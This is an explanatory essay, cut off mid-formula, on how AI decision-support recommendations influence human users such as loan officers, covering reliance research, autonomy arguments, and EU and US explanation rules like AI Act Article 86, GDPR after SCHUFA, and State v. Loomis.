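# What users of AI decision support need to understand about how the system shapes their choices

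## Two things a user can understand about a decision-support system

AI decision support is software that supplies advice, a score, a summary or an argument to a person who then makes a decision. Hospitals run systems that alert clinicians to a risk of sepsis, judges consult algorithms before they rule on parole, and office workers ask a chatbot for a first draft and then edit it. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025), a philosophical paper on how such systems affect the people who work with them, defines decision support as any interaction in which a person takes AI output as input for a decision. This wide definition excludes little besides software that acts without a person making the decision.

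The user is the person who decides with the system's help. The affected person is the one the decision is about, such as a patient, a prisoner or a job candidate. Buijsman and colleagues observe that earlier work on AI and autonomy mostly concerned affected persons. The two groups need to know different things. Someone whose application fails wants to know why, and what to change next time. The person who rejected it wants to know how the software affected her own judgement.

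A loan officer at a bank, for example, opens an application and sees the applicant's income, debts and repayment history, along with the system's recommendation to approve or decline. She reads the recommendation and then decides. The officer is the user, the applicant is the affected person, and the bank, which put the system into use, is the deployer.

### From the applicant's data to the officer's decision

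The model turns a loan applicant's data into a recommendation, and the loan officer then uses the recommendation, the file and her own experience to make a decision. Technical transparency is information about how the model gets from data to recommendation. Influence is any change that the recommendation causes in the officer's decision or in how she reaches it, whether or not anyone intended it. Crompton (2021), in *The decision-point-dilemma*, notes that decision support can sway its users a great deal, and that researchers have mostly studied intended influence.

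Suppose the bank gives the officer the whole model, a simple scorecard, and she can use its weights to work out any recommendation by hand. Kieser, Tschisgale and Wulff (2025), in *AI-aided Decision-Making in Education*, use the standard term "simulatability" to mean that a person can follow each step from the input to the result. The officer can now predict the recommendation for any applicant, but she still cannot tell how often it changes her decision, because the weights contain no information about her. The same scorecard could influence a second officer very differently. The first officer writes down her own verdict before she looks at the recommendation and almost never revises it. The second reads the recommendation first and then goes through the file for reasons to support it.

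An officer who doesn't know what is in the model could also learn a good deal about its influence on her decisions if the bank had her decide some applications without the recommendation and compared the results. The two kinds of knowledge can affect each other. An officer who learns that the scorecard ignores savings may give it less weight for applicants with large savings, and its influence will shrink. But she would have to look at her decisions, not the scorecard, to find out whether this had happened.

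Writing on transparency easily confuses how a system works with how it affects its user's decisions. *Users are the North Star for AI Transparency* (Mei, Saxon and colleagues, 2023) collects seven meanings of the word, from disclosure of how a company gathers data to explanations of how a system functions. All seven concern the data, the system or its treatment of people, rather than the output's effect on the person who reads it. Kieser and colleagues imagine a system that warns teachers which students will fail an exam, and they call its prediction the "final decision", though later in the same chapter they assign final decision-making in high-stakes cases to humans. Even the word "influence" often refers to the model. *Visible Reasoning* (2026) describes an interface that ranks pieces of evidence by their influence on the AI's recommendation and lets the user remove a source and run the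 system again. A loan officer could learn from such a tool that the recommendation depends on one missed payment, but the ranking does not measure whether her decision depends on the recommendation.

### Counterfactuals, baselines and reliance

The recommendation influenced the officer's verdict if, without it, she would have decided differently or reached the same verdict in a different way. A claim about influence is therefore a counterfactual, a statement about what would have happened if something had been different. It needs a baseline, the situation with which the actual decision is compared.

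Whether a recommendation affected a decision can depend on the baseline used for comparison. Suppose an officer would decline an applicant on her own but would approve the same applicant if the system recommended approval. The system recommends declining, and she declines. The recommendation made no difference compared with having no system, but it changed the outcome compared with a recommendation to approve. A bank that tells its officers "the system did not affect this decision" therefore tells them very little unless it also states the baseline.

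Reliance is narrower than influence, and people often confuse it with trust. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experimental studies, describes trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour. An officer may distrust the system and follow it anyway because she has forty files to close by evening. Agreeing with the system does not show reliance either, because she might have approved the applicant without its recommendation. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines reliance only for cases where the AI's recommendation differs from the person's own, as the probability that she chooses the AI's.

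The definition of influence has to include how the officer reaches a decision as well as the decision itself. A recommendation that matches her first impression may lead her to stop reading, which would leave her verdict the same but make her less careful in reaching it. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people choose among AI advisors, cites evidence that agreement with an AI's conclusion can reduce scrutiny of its reasoning.

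Appropriate reliance means following the system when it is right and not following it when it is wrong. Over-reliance is accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice. Measures of reliance sometimes don't show whether the advice influenced the decision. Raees and Papangelis found that ten of their 22 studies mainly score whether the final decision was correct. This scoring counts a loan officer as over-reliant if she was already going to approve a bad loan and then sees a mistaken recommendation to approve it, even though the recommendation changed nothing. Another ten studies use measures that count only cases in which the person's first view differs from the advice.

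Users can also follow a system's advice more often without getting better at judging when it is right. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment that compared several ways of presenting AI advice. Participants with one interface followed 67.8% of the correct advice, and participants with another followed 77.4%. But the second group also overrode less of the wrong advice, 35.4% compared with 43.8%. They were more willing to go along with the system and no better at telling its good advice from its bad. Lenders face an extra difficulty because a loan officer rarely finds out whether an applicant she declined would have repaid.

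### Vaassen's causal account of transparency

Some accounts of transparency require more than disclosure. In *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, Vaassen (2022) counts a system as transparent to a person to the extent that the person is "in a position to grasp the causal explanations of its outcomes". He borrows a test for causal explanation from the philosophy of science. One thing causally explains another if changing the first, while leaving the other causes alone, is associated with a change in the second or in its probability. His example is a failed job application. If changing only the references would change the chances of success, the references help to explain the failure.

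On this account, transparency comes in degrees, and a person can have it before a decision is made. For example, a student can know that she would be turned down this year because she has not finished her degree. No one has to inspect the model's internals, because an auditor can work out which differences matter by varying the inputs and recording the outputs. A list of the nodes that fired inside a neural network may be a true causal explanation but useless to the applicant. Vaassen's account therefore already differs somewhat from the example of the officer with her sheet of weights.

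He wants transparency for the sake of autonomy, which he understands as the ability to shape one's life through deliberate action. To separate this concern from worries about error or bias, he imagines GOV-1, an algorithm that selects candidates for government jobs. It is more reliable than any human panel, people trust it, and rejected candidates can demand a second review by other means. But nobody knows how it weighs the answers on its questionnaire. A student who hopes for a government career therefore cannot tell whether to work for higher grades or go on an exchange programme, so she loses some control over her life even though GOV-1 never treats her unfairly.

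As worded, this account doesn't cover how the recommendation affects the loan officer. The definition concerns the system's outcomes, and at the bank the outcome is a recommendation. An officer who understands exactly why the screen shows "decline" meets the definition, but she may still have no idea how seeing that word affects her. The gap is easy to miss in Vaassen's examples because the algorithm's verdict there is the decision.

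The causal test also works well here. The officer's decision is the effect and the recommendation is the possible cause, so the test is whether her decision changes when the recommendation changes and the application stays the same. Vaassen remarks in passing that hiring committees with an implicit bias may repeatedly mark down foreign-sounding names without any member believing that such names matter, so the pattern is real but doesn't appear in their reasons. An officer can be in the same position. She may sincerely cite a thin employment history and never mention the recommendation that prompted her to look for it.

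An applicant can, in principle, change the application and submit it again, but the officer cannot unsee the recommendation, so she cannot test how it affected her judgment in the case in front of her. She can only learn about a pattern across many cases, and somebody else will usually have to measure it for her. Vaassen values causal explanation because it allows people to predict and affect what happens to them. An applicant can use such an explanation to improve the application, while an officer can use it to change how she works, for instance by forming a view before she looks at the recommendation, or by reopening the kinds of file on which it influences her most.

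### Reasons for wanting users to understand influence

Buijsman and colleagues argue from the autonomy of the person who decides. They divide autonomy within a field of work into competence and authenticity. Competence includes knowing when to let a tool run and when to stop and question it. A radiologist who sees that a patient has failed to hold their breath knows that the scan will be bad. Most AI systems give no comparable sign of failure, so the user's sense of certainty becomes a poor guide. The loan officer may feel sure about an approval partly because the system's output matched her opinion. If the output also shaped that opinion, the match is not independent evidence.

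Authenticity means that the officer's values are her own. Buijsman and colleagues accept that people's values change, and require only that a person be able in principle to notice the change. Suppose the system tends to recommend against self-employed applicants, and after two years the officer has become stricter with them too, even when the system is down. She might endorse the stricter standard if she thought about it, but she can't endorse or reject it until she knows that she has changed.

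The argument from responsibility starts from the fact that a loan decision involves a value judgement about how much risk of default is worth taking to lend to a first-time borrower. Zeiser argues in *Owning Decisions* (2024) that decision support makes it hard to say whose value judgement a decision reflects, even when the system describes without recommending. Showing the loan officer a bare risk score in red would be enough. Schmidt, Baum and colleagues (2022) also connect explanation with the responsibility of the human in the loop, basing their argument on a case where the human and the system disagree. Agreement may be the harder case, because nothing then prompts the officer to ask whose judgement the decision reflects.

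The bank keeps an officer in the process partly to catch bad recommendations. The more she relies on the system, the less useful her review is as a check, and if she defers whenever they disagree, her signature adds no second opinion. Her skill may also fade. Buijsman and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Wessel in which financial professionals reported that, as they relied more on AI, they knew less about their customers and about how to do the work unaided. Those are self-reports, and the later study they cite, by Gerlich in 2025 on the loss of critical thinking, at most suggests that the problem is general.

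### The view that accurate advice is enough

One objection is that if the model is better than the officer at predicting who will repay, she should follow its recommendations, and it hardly matters whether she can describe its effect on her. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) describes a philosophical version of this view, called AI Preemptionism, but rejects it. On this view, the output of a system with a proven record should replace the user's own reasons rather than be added to them, because mixing better judgement with worse lowers accuracy.

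The experimental evidence contradicts this view less than one might expect. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* reports that the AI was right in 75% of trials. Participants overrode it in 30.5% of trials, and about two-thirds of those overrides rejected correct advice. They responded appropriately, following good advice or overriding bad, in roughly 64% of trials, so they would have done better by following the AI every time. However, *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues in which people who followed AI recommendations without scrutiny made worse decisions than people who stayed engaged with the reasoning. The two results are compatible because scrutiny helps when users can tell which recommendations are wrong, and otherwise mostly leads them to reject good advice.

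If the loan officer learns that the screen often changes her mind and reacts by overriding it more, her decisions may well get worse, because she can know how much the system influences her without knowing when it is wrong.

Still, accuracy is not enough. As Zeiser argued, a model can predict repayment very well without settling how much risk the bank ought to take. It can also lack information that the officer has. Buijsman and colleagues describe NarxCare, an American system that estimates whether a patient asking for opioids may be addicted. It counts painkillers that the patient bought for a pet and cannot account for the reason they were bought. Similarly, the loan officer might know that a gap in an applicant's income was due to parental leave.

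Lange's own proposal allows for such cases. The user defers to a reliable system by default, but withholds or reconsiders that deference in four situations: the question lies outside the field where the system has proved reliable, there is evidence of bias or recurring error, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider. The officer can check the first two with information about the model and its record. The other two require opinions and reasons formed independently of the system's recommendation. A colleague who saw the recommendation before forming an opinion is a weak second authority, and the officer's own reasons are weak if the recommendation prompted them. Lange's conditions therefore seem to require even an officer who usually defers to know something about how the system influences her, so that she can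 tell when to stop deferring, though Lange doesn't draw this conclusion.

If a senior colleague gave a verdict on every file before the officer opened it, the officer would have the same reasons to want to know the effect as she has with an AI system. One might object that this asks more of AI than of people, because a senior colleague who remarks "I'd decline that one" also sways the officer, and nobody measures it. Vaassen reports a similar objection from Zerilli and colleagues about transparency in general. His answer, which seems right here too, is that a standard based on autonomy applies to humans and machines alike.

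The opposing view is right only that not every loss of autonomy is a problem, which Buijsman and colleagues themselves concede. A programmer who can no longer write code unaided may be better off if she produces better code with help. A bank could likewise reasonably let a model predict repayment, but it should then tell its officers that the model makes the prediction and stop treating their signatures as an independent check.

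Even a user who understands a system accurately may not be free to disregard its advice. Doctors who prescribe more than NarxCare advises risk being labelled overprescribers and losing their licences. An officer whose bank similarly penalises overrides could know precisely how the recommendation influences her and still have little choice but to follow it. In a second paper, *The role of digital literacy in maintaining autonomy in AI decision-support* (2025), Buijsman and colleagues conclude that the role an organisation gives the system is crucial to preserving autonomy, even when users are told how uncertain its outputs are.

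## What laws and professional rules require to be explained

A bank that lends in the European Union has duties to explain under two regulations. The AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems much as product-safety law regulates machines, with stricter rules for "high-risk" uses, including credit scoring of individuals. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers how the bank and any credit agency it consults handle the applicant's personal data. The United States has no federal equivalent of either, and the duties there depend, for example, on whether the user is a doctor, a judge or a recruiter in California.

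Most of these rules protect the applicant or require the company that sells a system to inform the organisation that buys it. They do much less for the loan officer who reads the recommendation and signs the decision. When the rules consider the system's influence, they often do so only to determine whether someone else has a right to an explanation.

### What the AI Act requires for the bank and its officers

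The Act's main duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system and markets it under its own name. *Article 13*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires the provider to supply instructions with every high-risk system. These must cover the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, what could lower that accuracy, and the foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. Where appropriate, they must also cover how well the system performs for particular groups. For example, a provider might have to tell the bank that its model predicts default less reliably for applicants with short credit histories.

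Nearly all of this is technical transparency. The instructions must also help the deployer to interpret the output and "use it appropriately", but the accuracy figure measures only the system, so the bank doesn't learn how often officers follow a wrong recommendation. A vendor could probably comply in full without ever having watched an officer use the product. The instructions go to the bank, as the deployer, and Article 13 doesn't require anyone to show them to the officer.

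Article 14, on human oversight, comes closer to what she needs. In the European Commission's consolidated text, *Article 14* requires the provider to supply the system so that the people who oversee it can "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output. Point 4(b), which contains this duty, calls the tendency automation bias and singles out systems that provide information or recommendations for human decisions. If the bank assigns oversight to the officer, the duty is for her benefit.

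This duty concerns influence, but it is weak. It covers a possible tendency of people in general, so a provider might satisfy it with a paragraph on automation bias in the manual that would be equally true of every other product on the market. The officer would still not know how often the recommendation changes decisions at her bank, or on which kinds of file. Point 4(b) also covers only automatic reliance and over-reliance, so it leaves out other forms of influence, such as when an officer weighs a recommendation carefully and rightly changes her decision because of it.

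Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to disregard or override the output. A bank that penalises overrides would defeat the purpose of this requirement, although the article governs how the provider supplies the system, not how the bank treats its staff. The law firm DLA Piper advises deployers to record and analyse overrides and to use patterns of disagreement in monitoring and training. A bank that followed this advice would at least know where its officers and the system disagree, which it would not learn from Article 14(4)(b) alone.

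The duty that already applies to ordinary users is Article 4, on AI literacy, which covers all AI systems, not just high-risk ones. From February 2025, the Act required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Lawmakers softened this in July 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). Employers must now support the development of AI literacy but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The bank must take into account the officer's training and experience and the people on whom it uses the system. But it could meet the duty with a course on how credit models work that never mentions how a recommendation affects the person reading it.

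### The applicant's right under Article 86

Article 86 gives the applicant a right to an explanation from the bank when it bases a decision on a high-risk system's output. The decision must have legal effects or affect her to a similar degree, and she must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 86* entitles her to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

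The Article 86 right covers only the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, except safety components of critical infrastructure. Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025) review these uses in *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, a legal opinion published by Austria's social ministry. The uses include software that assesses creditworthiness, filters job applications, evaluates students' learning, prices life and health insurance, or sorts emergency patients by urgency. Article 86 does not cover AI that is high-risk only because it forms part of a regulated product under Annex I, as a good deal of medical software does.

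Unlike Article 13, Article 86 concerns the system's part in the decision. It is less clear how much the bank has to say about that part. The bank could describe it generally ("An officer considered your file together with a risk score") or causally ("The officer would have approved your loan if the system had not recommended declining it"). The general description fits the wording more easily, because the right is to an explanation of the system's role in the procedure. The causal claim would be far more informative, but a bank can rarely establish it for a single decision.

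BEUC, a federation of more than 40 European consumer organisations, wants the explanation to contain much more. *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (BEUC, 2026) says an explanation should be judged by whether it allows a person to use her other rights, including the right under Article 85 to complain to a supervisory authority. She would therefore need to know the system's purpose, the specific data about her that the bank used, the other inputs, and how the bank got from them to the outcome. BEUC also wants deployers to explain without being asked, and to give their reasons promptly if they think they owe no explanation.

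Most of that list concerns the system and its data. BEUC touches on influence when it says the applicant should be able to recognise a lack of effective human oversight. An officer who signs whatever the system recommends clearly isn't providing effective oversight, but an applicant could hardly detect this unless the bank disclosed something about how its officers use the recommendations. BEUC doesn't draw that conclusion or ask for figures on how often officers agree with or override the system. It is also an advocacy group describing what it wants official guidelines to contain, and a bank could use the wording of Article 86 to defend a much less detailed explanation.

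### Whether the 2026 amendments postponed Article 86

Under the original timetable, Articles 13, 14 and 86 would all have applied to credit-scoring systems from 2 August 2026. A few days before that date, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed Sections 1, 2 and 3 of the Act's Chapter III because technical standards and the national authorities that would supervise the rules were behind schedule. Articles 13 and 14, which are in Section 2, will now apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products under Annex I.

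On the face of the text, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. The Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties but not Chapter IX, which contains Article 86, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the general starting date did not change.

This right may be of little use to an applicant at present. It applies only when the system is high-risk, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are in Section 1 of Chapter III, which lawmakers postponed. A bank could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk until December 2027. The applicant could answer that Article 86 refers directly to Annex III, which lists credit scoring.

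The amended Article 111(2) is a bigger obstacle for her. If a high-risk system was on the market or in service before Chapter III starts to apply, the Act binds its operators only if the system's design changes significantly on or after that date. "Operator" includes deployers, according to the definitions in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act. Read literally, this means that a bank already using a scoring system owes no explanation under Article 86 today, and will owe none after December 2027 either unless someone significantly redesigns the system. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final compliance deadline, 2 August 2030.

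There is a reasonable argument against the literal reading. The preamble to the Omnibus explains the grace period by reference to certification and providers' obligations, which suggests that lawmakers had product requirements in mind, not an applicant's right to an explanation. It would also be strange to leave Article 86 out of the postponement and then exempt nearly every system it could apply to. Still, the wording of Article 111(2) favours the bank, so an applicant should not count on Article 86 alone. A deployer that wants to be safe should prepare now to answer requests.

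The placement of Article 86 also means that, until December 2027, an applicant may have a right to an explanation of a system that the bank has no duty under the Act to tell her about. Lawmakers postponed Section 3 of Chapter III, which includes the duty in Article 26(11) to tell people that a high-risk system is in use, but they did not postpone Article 86. Wendehorst and Dorffner agree with commentators who think Article 86 belongs beside Article 26, with the other main duties of deployers. If lawmakers had put it there, they would have postponed it too.

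### When a lender relies strongly on a score

The GDPR already applies, and its rules on automated decisions cover many of the same cases. Article 22 restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Article 15(1)(h) lets people subject to such decisions obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved" from the controller, the organisation responsible for processing their data.

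Lenders could long avoid Article 22 because it covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. According to Wendehorst and Dorffner, many lawyers thought the article did not apply if human involvement ensured a review of the individual case, even if the reviewer was subject to automation bias. On this view, a bank would have been outside the rule if a loan officer looked at each file, even if the officer nearly always agreed with the score.

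The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21) in December 2023 that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. A person who had been refused a loan had asked SCHUFA, a German credit agency, how it calculated their score. The agency outlined its method but kept the weights secret, and it argued that the lenders made the decisions. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to refusal.

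The agency's duty to explain therefore depends on how much the score influences the lender's decision. Two lenders might buy the same score for the same applicant. One treats it as a minor factor among many, and the other refuses nearly everyone below a cut-off. The score clearly counts as an automated decision only with the second lender, although the model and the data are identical.

The Court set no percentage for "strongly", and it relied on a pattern of low scores followed by refusals. That pattern alone cannot show how strongly officers draw on the score, since they might have refused the same applicants anyway. A bank that wants to know whether its use of scores falls under Article 22 has a good reason to measure their influence. It may also have a reason to avoid examining that influence too closely, since the answer could bring new duties. The judgment does not require the bank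 to tell its officers how strongly they rely on the score.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, the Court ruled on what the explanation must contain. According to BEUC's summary, an algorithm had rated a woman as financially unreliable when she wanted a phone contract, and the company that held the information refused to explain, partly on grounds of trade secrecy. The Court required a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that had actually produced her result. A complicated formula would not be enough, but telling her the extent to which different personal data would have led to a different result might be.

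That suggestion resembles Vaassen's causal test, but it applies the test to the effect of the applicant's data on her credit profile, not the effect of the score on the officer's decision. Although *SCHUFA* makes the duty to explain depend on the score's influence on the decision, the explanation the applicant receives is mainly about the model's output. She might learn that a higher income would have raised her score and still not know whether anyone at the phone company considered her case.

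Lawyers disagree about whether the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of specific automated decisions. BEUC reads the *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment as confirming that right. Dirutigliano and Baldini (2025), in *The Right to Explanation*, describe Articles 13 to 15 as mainly giving people information about automated processes, without a substantive right to a detailed explanation. The judgment supports BEUC, at least for decisions that fall under Article 22. The rules may change, because the European Commission has proposed amendments to the GDPR. These were not yet law when the law firm White & Case described the negotiations in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

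### Doubts about what Article 86 adds

*SCHUFA* brought many human decisions under the GDPR, and Wendehorst and Dorffner think this removed much of the need for a separate right in Article 86 of the AI Act. The European Parliament had inserted Article 86 into its draft six months before the judgment, when Article 22 of the GDPR seemed narrower. Wendehorst and Dorffner nevertheless reason that lawmakers can't have meant to pass a rule that added nothing. On their reading, Article 86 covers any use of a system in a decision procedure if that use can, by its nature, substantially influence the result.

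A loan officer might give the recommendation real weight but decide against it in a third of cases. Those decisions would be hard to call automated, so the GDPR right may well not apply, while Article 86 of the AI Act would apply on Wendehorst and Dorffner's reading. Recital 171 of the Act suggests a narrower scope, because it refers to decisions that rest mainly on the system's output. An officer who departs from the recommendation that often may fall outside that description.

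The two rights also overlap awkwardly. Under its third paragraph, Article 86 applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide the same right. BEUC takes this to mean that Article 86 does not apply wherever the GDPR's right to explanation does. If so, an applicant whose lender relied strongly on a score would get an explanation of the score's logic, while one whose lender relied on it less would get an explanation of its role. That seems backwards, since the score's role matters most when the lender relies on it strongly. The phrase "to the extent" allows a better reading, in which the GDPR displaces Article 86 only for the logic, and the applicant keeps her right to an explanation of the role.

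A system's influence on decisions also affects whether it counts as high-risk. Article 6(3) of the AI Act exempts some Annex III systems from that class because they do not materially influence the outcome of decisions. Most commentators, according to Wendehorst and Dorffner, think that this exemption also limits the right to an explanation under Article 86. A bank could then escape any request by claiming that its officers hardly look at the recommendation. Wendehorst and Dorffner would therefore accept the exemption only when it removes the system from the high-risk class at the provider's level. A bank that uses a high-risk system could not avoid explaining a decision by saying that it relied little on the system. This seems right, because otherwise the bank could use an unverified claim about the system's influence to avoid explaining that influence.

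Dirutigliano and Baldini report that scholars question whether anyone can translate a complex model into terms that a person can use. Models find correlations, which need not reflect any cause. One of their examples is dog ownership, which research has linked to lower creditworthiness. If a bank truthfully told an applicant that owning a dog had lowered her score, she would be puzzled and have nothing sensible to change. Dirutigliano and Baldini still support a right to explanation, provided that people can understand the explanations and act on them. The difficulty is smaller for the part of Article 86 that concerns the system's role, because a bank can describe when its officers see the score and what they may do with it without explaining the model.

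### Doctors, judges and businesses in the United States

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some clinical decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that the software lets health professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they are not meant to rely primarily on them. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued detailed guidance on this in 2022 and revised it in January 2026. The 2022 version recommended that makers describe in plain language the software's intended use, its inputs, the algorithm's logic and underlying data, and the validation results.

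The doctor thus receives information about how the software works, to limit its influence on her. The exemption depends on what the software enables and what its maker intends. The maker doesn't have to show that doctors actually review the basis for a recommendation, or that being able to review it makes them rely less on the recommendation. The FDA's 2022 guidance treated software for urgent decisions, such as a sepsis alarm, as outside the exemption, because a doctor in that position has no time to review the basis. A maker that doesn't want to disclose the basis can give up the exemption and market the product as a regulated device.

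A federal health-IT rule called HTI-1, which the Department of Health and Human Services published in January 2024, is more specific. Since January 2025, it has required developers that supply predictive tools with federally certified electronic health record systems to let users see 31 "source attributes", which cover matters such as training data, validity, fairness and maintenance. One attribute is the tool's intended role in decision-making, such as informing a clinician's management of a patient or replacing it. This describes the role the designers planned, not how clinicians actually use the tool. In December 2025 the department proposed removing the source-attribute requirements in a deregulatory rule called HTI-5, so a hospital would need to check whether that proposal has become final to know if the list is still mandatory.

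In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges keep using COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending, but required written cautions in every presentence report that contains its scores. Eric Loomis had objected that he could not examine the secret method behind the scores the trial judge received before sentencing him. The cautions state that the vendor keeps the method secret, that the scores identify high-risk groups rather than high-risk individuals, and that some studies had raised questions about unfair classification of minority offenders. They also state that nobody had yet completed a validation study on Wisconsin's population and that the developers had not designed the tool for sentencing.

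Here the explanation goes to the user before she decides, which is unusual. But every caution is about the tool, so a judge could read them all without learning whether a "high risk" label tends to lengthen the sentences she imposes.

The court tried to limit the scores' influence in other ways. It barred judges from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it required them to state other factors that independently support the sentence. The trial judge had said he would have given Loomis the same sentence without COMPAS. He may have been right, but he could not unsee the scores, and they may have prompted his other reasons.

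In 2025, California's privacy agency adopted rules that give consumers, including employees and job applicants, rights when businesses use automated decision-making technology. From January 2027, a business must notify consumers before using such technology for significant decisions, such as those about jobs, housing or health care. If a consumer asks, the business must also explain the technology's purpose and logic, the outcome for that consumer, and how it used the output to reach the decision. Lending decisions also count as significant, but many bank customers will not benefit because California's privacy statute exempts personal data covered by federal financial-privacy law.

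The California rules apply only where technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. They do not apply if a person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. These conditions describe a procedure, whereas the test in *SCHUFA* depends on how strongly the lender draws on the score. A recruiter in California who analyses every recommendation and then follows it every time would probably count as human involvement, and the job applicant would get no explanation. In Europe, the same recruiter's record of agreement could help to show that the decision was effectively automated.

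### The rules compared

| Rule | Who must be told | What | When | Model's workings or part in the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 4 | Staff who use AI | No fixed content; the employer supports their AI literacy | Since February 2025, with weaker wording since July 2026 | Either |
| AI Act, Article 13 | The deployer | Purpose, accuracy, risks, and how to interpret the output | With the system; from December 2027 (Annex III) or August 2028 (Annex I) | Workings and performance |
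| AI Act, Article 14(4)(b) | People who oversee the system | The possible tendency to rely on it automatically or too much | During use; same dates as Article 13 | Influence on the user, in general terms |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The affected person | The system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision | On request; since August 2026 on its face, but doubtful for existing systems | Part in the decision |
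| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h), after *SCHUFA* and *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* | The affected person | The procedure and principles that produced the result | On request; already applies | Workings; strong reliance on a score triggers the duty |
| FDA guidance on clinical decision support | The health professional | The basis for the recommendation | When she uses the software; a condition of exemption from device rules | Workings |
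| HTI-1 source attributes | Users of certified health record systems | Training data, validity, fairness, intended role and other items | Since January 2025; proposal to remove them in December 2025 | Mostly workings, plus the intended role |
| *State v. Loomis* | The sentencing judge in Wisconsin | Written cautions about COMPAS | In the presentence report; since 2016 | Limits of the tool |
| California rules on automated decision-making | The consumer, employee or job applicant | Purpose, logic, outcome and use of the output | Before use and on request; from January 2027 | Both, if no human is sufficiently involved |

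## How systems shape choices, and how much of it users notice

Article 14 of the AI Act names one form of influence, the tendency to rely on a system automatically or too much. Experiments have found others, and some can affect even a loan officer who reads every recommendation carefully. A system can influence her decisions through the order in which it shows her things, the points its summaries emphasise, and the aims its owner has built into it. It can also change how much evidence she asks for before deciding and how readily she says that she doesn't know. Some effects continue when she works without the system. The different effects leave different traces in her decisions, so a bank has to look for each one separately.

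### The order in which information appears

Amazon puts an AI-written summary of customer reviews above the reviews themselves. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested whether that position matters. They asked 278 Americans to imagine buying a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags for a friend. Participants rated each product on a five-point scale after reading the seller's description, and again after reading each of two other sources, an AI summary and a set of four customer reviews. One group read the summary before the reviews, and the other read the reviews first. The researchers edited each summary into a favourable and an unfavourable version and paired these with good or bad reviews, so the two sources sometimes disagreed.

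Wang and colleagues measured a source's influence by how much a participant's rating changed just after the source appeared. Their regression estimates imply that a summary moved attitudes towards its own verdict by about 0.9 points when it came before the reviews and about 0.4 points when it came after them. The reviews had roughly the same effect in either position. When the summary and the reviews disagreed, participants moved further towards the reviews, although Wang and colleagues had predicted the opposite.

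Unfavourable summaries moved people more than favourable ones, especially when they came first. Some of that difference may be due to the scale, since a participant who already likes a product after reading the seller's description can move down three or four points but up by one at most.

A summary therefore has most influence on someone who reads it first and then stops. The experiment put the reviews in front of participants, but shoppers can stop at the summary. Wang and colleagues cite 2025 research which found that Google users were less likely to click on links when an AI summary appeared. A loan officer whose screen opens with "decline" can also stop there if she can sign without opening the file, and the bank should be able to check its logs for how often she does. Reading the file may not correct a bad recommendation as well as the reviews corrected a bad summary. Several participants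 said they trusted reviews because people had written them, and a bank statement doesn't have that appeal.

### What a summary emphasises

Both versions of each summary in that experiment covered the same features of the product. Summaries in ordinary use also differ from their sources in what they include and in tone. *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something*, a Live Science article, describes research from the University of California, San Diego, in which 70 people read either original product reviews or chatbots' summaries of them. Those who read the summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the originals. The chatbots had changed the sentiment of the reviews in 26.5% of cases.

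The researchers think one cause is that language models give more weight to the beginning of a text than to what follows. A loan file often has its explanations at the end, such as a letter saying that a gap in income was parental leave. An officer who reads only the summary might never learn of the letter and would have no reason to suspect anything was missing. The experiment was small and measured what people said they would buy, so the 32-point gap may not carry over to other settings. But a bank can check for such omissions without experimenting on its officers, by comparing a sample of files with their summaries.

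### How much evidence the user asks for

Two loan officers can be equally good at telling bad loans from good ones and still make different mistakes. Suppose the first officer declines 69 out of 100 applicants who would default and 31 out of 100 who would repay. The second declines 84 of those who would default and 50 of those who would repay. The first judges 138 of the 200 applicants correctly and the second 134, so their accuracy is nearly the same. But the second officer needs less evidence to decline someone, so she turns down 19 more creditworthy applicants.

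Psychologists separate skill from the amount of evidence a person requires by means of signal detection theory. Let H be the hit rate, here the share of defaulters whom an officer declines, and let F be the false-alarm rate, the share of good applicants whom she declines. The function Z converts each proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. Her sensitivity, or skill, is

d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

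and her criterion, the evidence threshold, is

c = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)].

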